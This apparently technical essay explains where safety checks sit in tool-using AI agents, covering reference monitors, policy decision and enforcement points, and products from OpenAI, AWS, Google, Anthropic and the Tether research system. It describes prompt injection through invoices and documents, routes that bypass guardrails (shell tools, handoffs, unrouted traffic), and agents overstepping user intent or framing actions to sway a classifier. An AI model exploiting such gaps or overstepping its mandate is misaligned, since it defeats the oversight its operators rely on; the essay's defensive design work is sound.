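# Where the trust boundary sits between computing a safety signal and acting on it

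## The parts of a safety check and the reference monitor

An AI agent is a language model together with software that acts on what the model writes. The model itself only produces text. A developer can give it descriptions of tools (functions, commands, outside services), and the model can then reply with a *tool call*, a structured request to run one of them with particular arguments. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then proposes another call or stops. The agent affects the world outside the model only through this loop.

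The tool call is also the obvious place for a safety check, since it is the last moment when the action is still only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) builds its review of the field around this moment. It includes tool calls that read data as well as those that change it. An agent that opens an inbox has changed nothing, but the messages become part of the model's input, and one of them may contain hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent (*prompt injection*). There is also a lot to check. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

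Agent frameworks call this kind of check a *guardrail*. It can be ten lines of code in the same program as the agent, or it can consist of several components. A *detector* computes a *safety signal*, which is any output that helps to decide whether an action is safe, such as a score, a label or an approval. Another component, perhaps on another company's servers, uses the signal to allow or stop the action. The check then contains a *trust boundary*, a line across which one component relies on data that it did not produce and cannot fully verify.

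### One payment in six steps

For example, an agent pays suppliers for a team that has set a daily limit of 10 credits. The agent has spent 5 credits today. It reads an invoice from a printing firm and proposes a tool call to pay the firm 4 credits. A check on that call has six steps.

1. Collect the inputs. The software gathers the proposed call (payee, account number, amount), the day's spending from a ledger, the team's list of approved suppliers and the text of the invoice.
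2. Compute the signal. A detector reads the invoice and the call and returns a score, say 0.03, for the chance that an attacker planted the request.
3. Decide. The *decision point* combines the score with the team's rules. The printer is on the list, 5 + 4 = 9 is within the limit, and the score is low. The outcome is a *verdict* on this one payment: allow, deny or ask a person. Here it is allow.
4. Send the verdict to whatever component controls the payment tool.
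5. Enforce. That component, the *enforcement point*, releases the call to the bank. Had the verdict been deny, it would have blocked the call and returned a refusal to the model.
6. Record. The software logs the call, the signal and the verdict, and raises the day's total to 9.

The next check depends on this payment being recorded. If the agent then proposes a payment of 3 credits, the decision point adds it to the 9 in the ledger and refuses. If the ledger had missed the printer's payment, it would still show 5, and the decision point would approve the new payment because the sum would be 8. The team would end the day at 12 credits, even though both verdicts looked correct.

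Whether 9 exceeds 10 has a definite answer, which is right if the ledger is right, while the score of 0.03 is an estimate, usually one model's estimate of whether some text has misled another model. It makes sense to require every condition to hold before a payment goes out. A bad score can then block a good payment or fail to block a fraudulent one, but it cannot let the team's spending exceed 10.

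### Anderson's reference monitor

The theory behind such checks is half a century older than the agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to work out what that would take. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), starts from the threat of a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to subvert the operating system. An agent that has read a poisoned invoice is in a similar position, because its credentials are valid but its instructions come from somebody else.

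Anderson's answer is the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells. The paying agent would have a row and the bank's payment tool a column. The daily limit doesn't quite fit this matrix, because the content of the cell where that row and column meet has to change with every payment.

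Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the check can cancel it. It must always be invoked. It must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

"Always invoked" is a strict requirement. If some programs escape the check, Anderson counts them as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Suppose the paying agent also has a general command-line tool that can reach the bank's website. If the team leaves the command line outside the check, both the command line and the language model that types into it become part of the apparatus. Nobody can verify a language model in Anderson's sense, so the team has to put the command line behind the check too.

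Anderson applies the requirements to the HIS 635, a computer of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Redrawing the boundary to treat GCOS III itself as the monitor would meet that requirement but fail two others. GCOS III was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it, so it was not tamper-proof.

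An AI detector that is a language model is much further beyond complete analysis than GCOS III was, and it reads text that attackers can write. By Anderson's standard, it cannot be the reference monitor or any part of one. The enforcement point and a few plain rules, such as the sum and the supplier list, can, with care, meet that standard. This is a reason to keep the detector outside the small trusted part and treat its score as one more input, however good the score usually is.

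### Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Two of them restate Anderson's requirements and give further reasons. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small and simple so that people can inspect it line by line. They need to do this because normal users do not try improper paths, so errors that open such paths do not show up in normal use. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, which Saltzer and Schroeder extend to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They are sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

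*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses a request unless it finds a reason to permit it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for spotting forbidden things tends to let something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. The team's list of approved suppliers grants permission, so if the printer is missing from it, the printer will telephone. A prompt-injection detector looks for signs of attack and passes everything else, so its misses may go unnoticed. This is a reason to use a detector in addition to a list of permitted actions, never instead of one.

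*Least privilege* gives each program only the authority its task needs. If the bank itself caps the agent's account at 10 credits a day, that cap holds whatever happens to the check.

*Separation of privilege* supports splitting a check in two only if both parts must approve an action. A lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, and Saltzer and Schroeder point out that different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys, so that no single breach is enough. In the ordinary arrangement, the enforcement point simply follows the verdict, so an attacker who controls either the decision point or the enforcement point can release a payment. To get the benefit of two keys, the enforcement point has to apply some condition of its own, for instance by refusing any single payment above 10 credits whatever the verdict.

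The principle of *least common mechanism* is also an argument against the split, or at least against sharing. It holds that designers should minimise any mechanism that all users depend on, partly because such a mechanism has to satisfy every one of them. A decision service shared by many teams is a mechanism of this kind.

Saltzer and Schroeder offer the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, finds that least privilege and separation of privilege became staples of security work, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". Simplicity and complete mediation are Anderson's requirements that the monitor be small and that it always run.

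### The confused deputy

A check can run every time, untampered, and still permit the wrong action. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, in the same directory. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission, and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both its operators and its user, and had no way to indicate which of them a given request relied on. He proposes using a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the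 compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

The paying agent is a deputy too. It has the team's authority to pay, but it takes the account number from an invoice. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection in these terms, as untrusted content borrowing the human user's authority. Checking whether *this agent* may make payments is close to useless, because the check will pass every time. The check has to establish whether the team, rather than the invoice's author, approves of this payee and this amount. Capabilities help with part of that. A ticket for each approved supplier's account would stop payments to strangers, but an injected instruction could still lead the agent to pay the printer twice.

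### Decision, enforcement and information points

The names for the separate parts of a check come from computer networking, where a router that can reserve bandwidth needs a rule about who may reserve it. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000; RFC 2753) defines the policy decision point (PDP) as the point where policy decisions are made and the policy enforcement point (PEP) as the point where they are "actually enforced". When a message needs a decision, the enforcement point sends a request to the decision point, then accepts or refuses according to the reply. It must send the request even when the message contains no policy information, so that nobody can avoid the check by leaving that information out. The decision point may send a notice at any time to change an earlier decision.

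XACML 3.0 (OASIS, 2013), a standard language for writing access policies, uses the same two terms and defines two more roles. A *policy administration point* creates the policies. A *policy information point* (PIP) supplies attribute values, which are facts about the requester, the resource, the action or the surroundings. For the paying agent, the ledger and the supplier list are information points. A decision in XACML can also include obligations, which are actions the enforcement point must take when it enforces the decision, such as writing a log entry. An enforcement point that cannot interpret or fulfil an obligation must deny access.

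The US standards agency NIST divides the decision point further in its guidance on "zero trust" networks, in which no request is considered safe merely because of where it comes from. A policy engine makes the decision, and a policy administrator carries it out by sending commands to the enforcement point. In the payment example, these are the third and fourth steps, deciding and sending.

None of these schemes has a separate component for an AI detector. It fits most naturally among the information points, beside the ledger, and NIST already lists threat-intelligence feeds and activity logs as inputs to the policy engine. Unlike the ledger's records, however, a detector's output is a guess. The decision point can't distinguish a record from a guess by the form of the attribute value, so whoever writes the policy has to know which one each input supplies.

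### Why designers separated the roles

OASIS explains why a large organisation would want a separate decision point. The personnel, legal, finance and information-systems departments each own part of the security policy, while the mail system, the remote-access system and others each enforce part of it. If administrators configure every enforcement point by hand, changing the policy is expensive and unreliable, and it is practically impossible to see the current policy as a whole. With a separate decision point, the policy can change without changes to the enforcing code. For example, a team can lower its limit from 10 credits to 8 by editing one number.

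One policy can also serve many systems, which matters when the policy limits total spending. Suppose the agent can pay by bank transfer, by company card and through an online marketplace, and each route has its own separate check with a limit of 10. Total spending can then reach 30 even if every check works correctly. To limit the total, the team must either track it in one place or divide the allowance among the routes beforehand.

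Yavatkar and colleagues note, however, that policies which depend on local and fast-changing conditions may work better on the router itself, and that contacting a remote server for every request could cause long delays. They allow a local decision point to refuse requests, while the remote one makes the final decision on any request the local one lets through. They also allow the decision point and the enforcement point to sit on the same machine. The two are roles, and a single program can fill both. Deployed agent products put them in quite different places.

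### What the split costs

The classical monitor holds the facts it needs inside the mechanism that controls access, so it needs no correspondence between separate parts. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a hardware register that holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the number of locations beyond it that the program may use. Hardware in the path to memory compares every address with those two numbers and passes or blocks the access. The address it compares is the same one that goes to memory, and nothing can change between the comparison and the access because there is no interval between them.

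Once the parts are separate, the enforcement point has only a message about the facts. The reference monitor concept does not cover the security of that message, because Anderson explicitly excludes the protection of communications and assumes that something else provides it. He observed that networked computers accepted each other's messages on the "questionable basis" that the sender was secure, and that a malicious user in control of one machine might compromise them all. Later standards address attacks on the messages themselves. Yavatkar and colleagues require the decision and enforcement points to be able to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and the threat model in OASIS's standard covers replay, insertion, deletion and modification.

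Even if every message arrives intact and from the right sender, an allow verdict can be wrong in three ways:

- A false signal: the detector gives the printer's invoice a score of 0.03 although a fraudster wrote it, and the payment goes out.
- An old signal: the ledger showed 5 credits when the decision point read it, but a colleague's agent spends another 4 before this payment of 4 takes effect, and the day ends at 13.
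- A signal about the wrong thing: the decision point approves 4 credits to the printer's account, and the call that reaches the bank contains a different account number.

Even the register design can produce a false signal because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, the supervisor program that loads the register could load the wrong limits. False signals are far more common with an AI detector, which relies on an estimate instead of a stored number. The other two faults cannot occur in that register and arise when computing the signal is separated from acting on it. Security engineers call one of them, the old signal, a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If a verdict never arrives, the enforcement point has no signal at all, so someone must have decided in advance whether it pays or refuses.

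The faults are worth separating because fixing one does little to fix the others. A team could buy a much better detector and still overspend because its ledger reading is two seconds old. It could sign every verdict and tie it to an exact account number, and a fraudulent invoice with a score of 0.03 would still go through, now with a valid signature. An attacker needs only one of the three faults. If the detector is excellent, the attacker would do better to submit an honest invoice, wait for the approval, and then change the account number. Measuring the detector's accuracy would not reveal this weakness.

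## Where to put the decision and the enforcement

A team can put a check at almost any point between the model's text and the bank's ledger. A check close to the model can use the conversation that led to a payment, but the agent may have other ways to pay that avoid the check. Every payment has to pass a check close to the bank, but by then the conversation is no longer available. The main places for a check, from nearest the model to farthest, are the model's instructions, the agent framework, a network gateway, the operating system and the tool itself. A team can use several of these, and it can decide whether to allow a payment in one place and enforce that decision in another.

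### The model's instructions

The easiest check to add is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of the conversation, such as "never spend more than 10 credits a day." The model is then its own decision point, and there is no enforcement point. This check has more context than any check further out, because the model's input includes everything the agent has read. But the invoice is part of that input, and its writer can include text that argues against the rule. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that a user with a good reason, or hidden text in a document, can get a model to abandon its instructions.

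Microsoft ran an internal test with 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate prompts on an agent restrained only by safety instructions. It reported a violation rate of 26.67%, or more than one in four of the adversarial scenarios. The test is small, and a newer model might well do better. But an attacker can keep sending invoices, so even a much lower rate would be too high for a rule about money. Instructions are still worth having because they reduce the number of bad calls that another check has to stop.

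### The agent framework

The framework is the code that runs the agent's loop. Just before it runs a tool, it can call a hook, which is a function the developer supplies. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, this hook is called a *tool guardrail*. It can let the call through, skip it and return a message to the model, or halt the run. Because a guardrail is ordinary code, it can use the exact arguments of the call and anything else in the program. For example, a guardrail on the function that pays suppliers could check the ledger to see whether a payment would exceed the daily limit.

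A tool guardrail runs only for the functions it wraps. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails don't apply to the tools that OpenAI hosts, or to the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and patching files. If an agent that makes payments has the shell tool, it can reach the bank's website from the command line without triggering the guardrail.

Handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, leave a different gap. OpenAI explains in *Guardrails and human review* that input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose one agent reads invoices and hands over to another that pays them. Neither the first agent's output guardrail nor the second agent's input guardrail runs, so neither checks what passes between them. OpenAI describes tool guardrails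 only for function tools, so a developer shouldn't count on one to check the handoff.

OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. Its approval mechanism follows this advice by letting the developer mark a tool as needing approval. The run then pauses when an agent calls that tool, even after a handoff.

Anyone who can change the agent's code can change the hook. That includes every developer on the project, and may include the agent itself if its tools can write to the code's directory.

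### A network gateway

A gateway is a separate server that carries traffic between the agent and its tools, so an agent that can rewrite its own code still can't rewrite a check that runs on the gateway. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells such a check as AgentCore Policy. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a policy engine, attached to a gateway, that evaluates each request before allowing or denying access to a tool. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues that the check has to be outside the agent because the model's plan can't be trusted. AWS accepts that checks in the agent's or the tool's code are more robust than prompts, but says they become hard to audit when scattered across many services.

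Developers write the rules in Cedar, a policy language with two kinds of statement, permit and forbid. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a forbid overrides every permit. A rule can use data from sources that aren't equally trustworthy. In AWS's example, a bulk discount requires a platinum customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from an identity token that the model can't alter, while the quantity comes from the tool call, which the model wrote. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always forbid, so the model doesn't propose it.

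Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, which makes its rules easy to analyse mathematically. But as InfoQ (2026) points out, the same request therefore always gets the same answer, whatever happened before it. Suppose a rule permits payments of up to 10 credits to approved suppliers, and the agent pays the printer 4 credits three times. Each call passes, so the team spends 12 credits in total.

AWS has since added Dogwood, a compatible language whose rules can depend on earlier events. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists uses such as requiring an approval before a transfer and keeping a running total under a budget. A Dogwood rule can also get a prompt-attack score from a detector and test it alongside other conditions. But according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules can only consider earlier events from a single policy session. If two colleagues each run the agent, each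 session can spend 10 credits, so the team can spend 20.

Rules like these take little time to evaluate. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which also sits between agents and their tool servers, adds less than a millisecond per call for typical rule sets, according to Microsoft's measurements. The gateway's weakness is that it checks only the traffic routed through it. Commands run from a command line on the agent's machine can bypass it unless the network blocks the connection. Administrators can also switch the temporal rules to a mode that logs their results without enforcing them.

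### Google's semantic governance policies

Google puts the decision and the enforcement in separate components. Its *semantic governance policies*, in Preview as of November 2026, are rules in plain English, such as one that allows refunds of up to $80. Agent Gateway is the enforcement point. The decision point is a separate policy engine, in which a language model acts as judge. From the description by Google Cloud, a check on the printer's payment would go like this:

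1. The agent sends the conversation to its model through Agent Gateway, with a token that identifies the agent.
2. The model replies with a tool call to pay 4 credits, and the gateway intercepts the reply.
3. The gateway uses the agent's identity to find the rules that apply. It sends the rules, the proposed call and the chat history to the policy engine.
4. The judge makes two comparisons, one between the call and what the user asked for, and one between the call and the rules. The call has to pass both.
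5. If it passes, the reaction is simple: the reply goes on to the agent unchanged. If it fails, the engine removes the call from the reply and puts a denial message in its place.

After a denial, the agent's software never receives a call it could run, so the developer doesn't have to add anything to the framework to enforce the verdict, and a bug in the agent can't cause it to ignore the verdict.

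But the judge checks the model's reply, not the connection to the bank. If the agent's own code makes a payment that the model didn't propose, the judge has no call to examine. If the model proposes running a script, the judge can read the command but may have no way to tell what the script will do. The gateway needs other checks for the rest of the traffic, and Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* sets out their order for outbound calls:

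- Access permissions come first. They apply to outbound connections from the agent to any tool, model or other agent, and the gateway refuses a connection that no policy permits.
- The gateway then looks up the destination in a registry of approved tools and services. If it isn't there, the team needs an access policy for that specific address.
- Content checks come last, and they are optional. A scanner called Model Armor searches tool traffic for injected instructions and sensitive data, and the semantic policies judge the tool calls.

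All of these work only if a developer has bound the agent to the gateway. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* warns that a team can't add the necessary settings to an agent already in service and has to redeploy it. The gateway handles only web (HTTP) traffic, and it can apply conditions such as which tool a request names only when the request uses the Model Context Protocol.

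The semantic check has other gaps. Google's published configuration calls the engine only for requests to certain web paths used by the common model providers' interfaces. If the agent calls its model through another path, the gateway never contacts the engine, so there is no verdict. The configuration blocks traffic when the engine fails to respond, but that safeguard doesn't apply here. The engine also doesn't support streamed replies, in which the model's text arrives piece by piece. An administrator can turn off the comparison with the user's request, or choose a dry-run mode that logs verdicts but allows every call. Each change takes one line of configuration, so the team has to trust everyone who can edit it.

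Google calls access permissions, rate limits and network security essential alongside the judge. Its own example, which Pogorelec retells, illustrates why the judge and these controls are both necessary. A finance team's agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. One rule keeps unreleased quarterly results inside the company. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. Later the agent reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts, and the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. Permissions would not have stopped the email to the investor or the deletion, because the agent was allowed to send email and delete drafts.

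However, the judge can be wrong. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that its verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. If the agent has no permission to delete drafts, a mistaken verdict can't cause a deletion. Sehrawat also explains that the judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, so it has no ledger to consult. It could apply a daily limit only to spending that appears in that text. The judge is therefore well suited to checking "pay only for things the user ordered" but poorly suited to checking the limit of 10 credits.

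### The operating system

Shell commands are hard to check at any of the places discussed so far, because a command's text may reveal little about its effects. Reading `python report.py` before it runs gives almost no information, and watching it run may reveal the problem only after data has leaked. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the command where its effects can still be undone.

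Tether runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It also records the command's *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. From these it infers a sequence of abstract actions of 11 kinds, including read, copy and upload. A policy engine then checks the actions. Tether commits the file changes and forwards the network requests only if the policy permits every action so far, and otherwise discards them. The inference is deliberately cautious, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data went from the first to the second.

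The engine keeps a sensitivity label for every file and another for the agent's context, meaning whatever the agent has read. In a sample policy the labels rise from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Write L(f) for the label of file f, and T for the label of the context. Then, in simplified form:

- Reading f changes T to max(T, L(f)).
- Copying f to g changes L(g) to L(f), or to the label of g's directory if that is higher.
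- Uploading f to an unapproved host requires max(T, L(f)) to be Public.

Identical commands can therefore get opposite verdicts. Suppose an agent uploads a public report to GitHub, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a sensitive inventory over the report, which raises the report's label to Sensitive. When the agent repeats the upload command, Tether denies it. Tether would also deny it if the agent had passed the inventory through any number of intermediate files.

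Rules about past events have more difficulty with chains of copies. Sistla and colleagues calculate that a Dogwood policy needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns to catch every chain of up to k copies, where m is the number of kinds of copying action. For three kinds of action and up to three copies, that makes 39 patterns, none of which catches a chain of four copies. A single broad rule would catch every chain, but it would also block harmless uploads.

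Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program. They proved, for instance, that adding a permissive rule can't override an existing denial. They also proved that under their test policy Secret data never reaches a host outside the local network, however long the sequence of actions. But the proofs only cover abstract actions. If the tracer misses a system call, the engine may never receive the corresponding action, and data can leave even though the proof is correct. The researchers tested the translation from system calls to actions with randomly generated file operations and with an attacking agent. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed gaps such as missing hard links (second names for the same file). Tether also relies on the operating system's kernel, which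 is much larger than GCOS III was, so Anderson would not have considered the whole system small enough to verify.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which some of the agents had a harmful side task. Among the runs Tether can model, it blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In its default configuration, Claude Code's Auto Mode, which relies on a language model, blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, which many teams would want to know about anyway. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files whether or not anyone uses their contents.

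The perfect score depends heavily on including only runs that Tether can model. In 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs, a person or another system would have to judge content that system calls don't reveal, such as whether code in a file the agent may edit is malicious. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can detect but has to block outright or refer to the user. The researchers also refined their policy on benchmark runs, so a team with different work would probably see more false alarms at first.

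Sistla and colleagues do not report the delay per command. They say that strace, the tracing tool they used, slowed their experiments significantly, and they suggest faster tools. The policy has 24 rules, plus lists of paths and hosts, and took several rounds of revision.

For the paying agent, Tether could stop the shell from contacting the bank, but it couldn't enforce the daily limit. None of its 11 actions is a payment, and its prototype can't generally read encrypted web requests, which is where the amount would be.

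Another approach is to restrict what a program can do, which removes the need to infer it. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents a runtime for scripts written in a small language. A script can reach the machine only through operations the runtime provides, and a Cedar policy has to authorise each one. This avoids the tracing, but the scripts have to be written in that language.

A check at this level applies only to the processes inside it. In the open-source framework Strands Agents, for example, commands and generated code run in a sandbox, but the agent's own process runs outside it, and so does any tool that runs within that process.

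### The tool itself

A daily cap of 10 credits enforced by the bank applies to every payment from the account, whether it comes from the payment function, the shell, a colleague's agent or a thief with the password. The bank also has the current total, so nobody has to send it. But it doesn't have the invoice or the conversation, so it can't tell whether the team wanted a particular payment, and it will refuse a genuine payment that exceeds the cap and accept a fraudulent one that doesn't. The bank and anyone who administers the account can change the cap, which is a good reason to keep the administrator's password away from the agent.

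AWS's objection that checks scattered across tools are hard to audit is strongest for business rules that change often. It is much weaker for a spending cap or a read-only database account, because these limits are short and rarely change. It makes sense to set such limits at the tool where possible, and to leave rules that depend on the conversation to a check nearer the model. The team may not own the tool, though, and some tools have no such setting.

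### Listing every route to an effect

It is better to start from the effect and work backwards, because looking only at what passes through the check won't reveal the routes that go around it.

1. Describe the effect without mentioning a tool. "Money leaves the team's accounts" is better than "the agent calls the payment function".
2. List everything that can cause the effect, such as accounts, cards, passwords and access tokens, and who or what can use each of them.
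3. List the ways the agent could get to these. Include built-in and hosted tools, scripts that it can write, agents that it can hand work to, scheduled jobs and automatic retries.
4. For each route, write down which component can stop the action and which settings that depends on, such as a guardrail's attachment to a function, a gateway binding or a path filter.
5. Attempt something forbidden but harmless by each route, such as a tiny payment to a test account that isn't on the supplier list. Mark the route as checked only if the attempt fails and a log shows which component refused it. If nobody can test the route, mark it as unchecked.
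6. For each unchecked route, remove the credential, send the traffic through a check or set a limit at the tool. Repeat the exercise whenever someone adds a tool, an agent or a model provider.

For example, suppose the team's only check is a tool guardrail on the payment function. The inventory might look like this:

| Route to a payment | What can stop it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The paying agent calls the payment function | The tool guardrail | Checked |
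| Another agent, after a handoff, calls its own copy of the function | Nothing, unless a developer attached the guardrail there too | Unchecked |
| The shell tool contacts the bank's website | Nothing, since the shell tool bypasses guardrails | Unchecked |
| The computer-control tool operates the bank's website in a browser | Nothing, for the same reason | Unchecked |
| A nightly script retries failed payments | Nothing, since the script contacts the bank directly | Unchecked |
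| The agent uses the company card on an online marketplace | Nothing | Unchecked |

A daily cap at the bank would limit every route here except the company card. The card needs its own cap, taken out of the same 10 credits.

### The four systems compared

The systems differ in who makes the decision and in how much a team has to trust before relying on that decision.

| System | Who supplies the inputs | Who decides | Who enforces | What the team must trust |
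|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool guardrail in the OpenAI Agents SDK | The model writes the arguments, and the developer's program supplies the rest | The developer's function | The framework, within the agent's program | The agent's code and everyone who can edit it |
| AgentCore Policy | The model writes the arguments, an identity token describes the user, and the session supplies the history | Cedar or Dogwood rules in the policy engine | AgentCore Gateway | AWS, the administrators of the rules, and a network with no way around the gateway |
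| Google's semantic governance policies | The user and the model produce the conversation and the proposed call, and administrators write the rules | A language model in the policy engine | Agent Gateway, on the model's reply | Google, the judge's reading of the text, the path filter, and the administrators of the settings |
| Tether | The system-call tracer and the network proxy report the effects, and the policy's author sets the first labels | The policy engine in Lean | The temporary file layer and the proxy | The kernel, the tracer, the proxy, and the translation into abstract actions |

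## What the detector should read

A detector judges only the inputs it receives, so it can process them correctly and still give the wrong answer. Sometimes an input is missing, as when the ledger omits the printer's payment and the team ends the day at 12 credits. Irrelevant inputs can also cause errors, because a long conversation gives a language model more to misread. The most dangerous inputs come from the party that the check is meant to restrain. For example, the sender of an invoice can write on it that the finance director has approved it, so that sentence doesn't prove the director did.

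### Three questions for each input

Before connecting an input to a detector, a designer can ask who wrote it, who could have changed it before the detector reads it, and whether the verdict needs it. For a payment to the printer, the answers might look like this:

| Input | Who wrote it? | Who could have changed it? | Does the verdict need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user | Anyone who can use the user's account | Yes, to establish what the team wants |
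| The proposed call | The model | The author of anything the model has read | Yes, because this is the action under judgement |
| The model's explanation of the call | The model | The author of anything the model has read | No |
| The invoice | The printer, or someone posing as the printer | Anyone with access to the mailbox | Yes, to compare the amount |
| The ledger | The payment software | Administrators, and any agent that can write to it | Yes, for the daily limit |
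| The supplier list | The team's bookkeeper | Anyone who can edit the file | Yes, for the account number |

The supplier list shows why the first two questions are separate. The bookkeeper is trustworthy, but if the list is a file the agent can edit, a misled agent can add a supplier and then pay it.

How much it matters who wrote the text a detector reads depends on whom the rule restrains. Google Cloud gives the example of a marketing agent that must not start a campaign without a manager's explicit approval. A user tells the agent to start one, and Google's policy engine refuses. In a second version, the user writes that a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the engine allows the call because the chat history now documents an approval. The user's word is enough if the rule exists to stop the agent from launching campaigns on its own initiative. But if the rule exists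 to stop employees from spending money without permission, the engine would need a record from the company's approval system, because the only evidence of approval in the chat is the user's own claim.

### What Claude Code's classifier reads

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier (a second language model) reviews many of the actions that would otherwise need the user's permission, including most shell commands and web requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose, the descriptions it attaches to its calls, and everything the tools return.

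Removing the agent's prose from the classifier's input prevents the agent from using it to justify an action to the classifier. An agent about to delete a server might write that the user implicitly approved the deletion, or that the server is definitely its own. A classifier that read this could accept these claims. Without the prose, the classifier has to compare the deletion with what the user actually asked for.

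Removing the tool results from the classifier's input keeps out most text written by strangers. Suppose a user asks for a summary of this week's invoices, and hidden text in one of them causes the agent to make a payment. The classifier receives the request for a summary and the call that moves money, but not the invoice. The request and the call don't match, whatever caused the call. A stranger's words can still reach the classifier if the agent copies them into the arguments of a call, such as the memo line of a payment.

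Anthropic also tried other selections of inputs on a test set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

- Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier perform worse. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.
- Giving the classifier only the tool calls produced the fewest missed dangers, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

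This is modest evidence, because the test set has only 52 actions and Anthropic reports the ranking without figures. It is still informative because the cases involve eager agents instead of attackers, so the extra text apparently did harm even though nobody had written it to deceive.

Other detectors can read what this classifier leaves out. In auto mode, a separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions before the agent receives them, and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and produce a call that looks acceptable to a classifier that never received the attacker's text. Anthropic similarly says that monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch bad intentions behind innocent-looking actions, and that the classifier can catch harmful actions when the reasoning looks innocent.

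### What the classifier can't tell

The main drawback is the loss of provenance, the record of where a value came from and what influenced it. If an agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in return for better resistance to injection.

For a coding agent, checking only the user's request and the proposed call is often a good trade-off, because sending passwords to an unfamiliar website is wrong wherever the idea came from. The trade-off is worse for the paying agent. Suppose the user says "pay the printer's invoice" and the agent proposes sending 4 credits to a particular account number. The number could come from the supplier list or from a forged invoice, and the call would look the same either way, so the check would need another way to verify the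 account.

Scripts are a partial exception. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what a command will really do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers the script's contents. It can do this because the agent wrote the file with a tool call. The contents of a downloaded script don't appear in any tool call, so the classifier can judge only the command. This may be one reason auto mode blocks downloading and running code by default, without trying to determine whether the code is harmful.

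A detector can still misread the right inputs. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

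### The delegation problem

An agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, which has its own conversation. The main agent's instruction appears in that conversation as the user's message. This defeats a check that relies on user messages to establish what the user wants.

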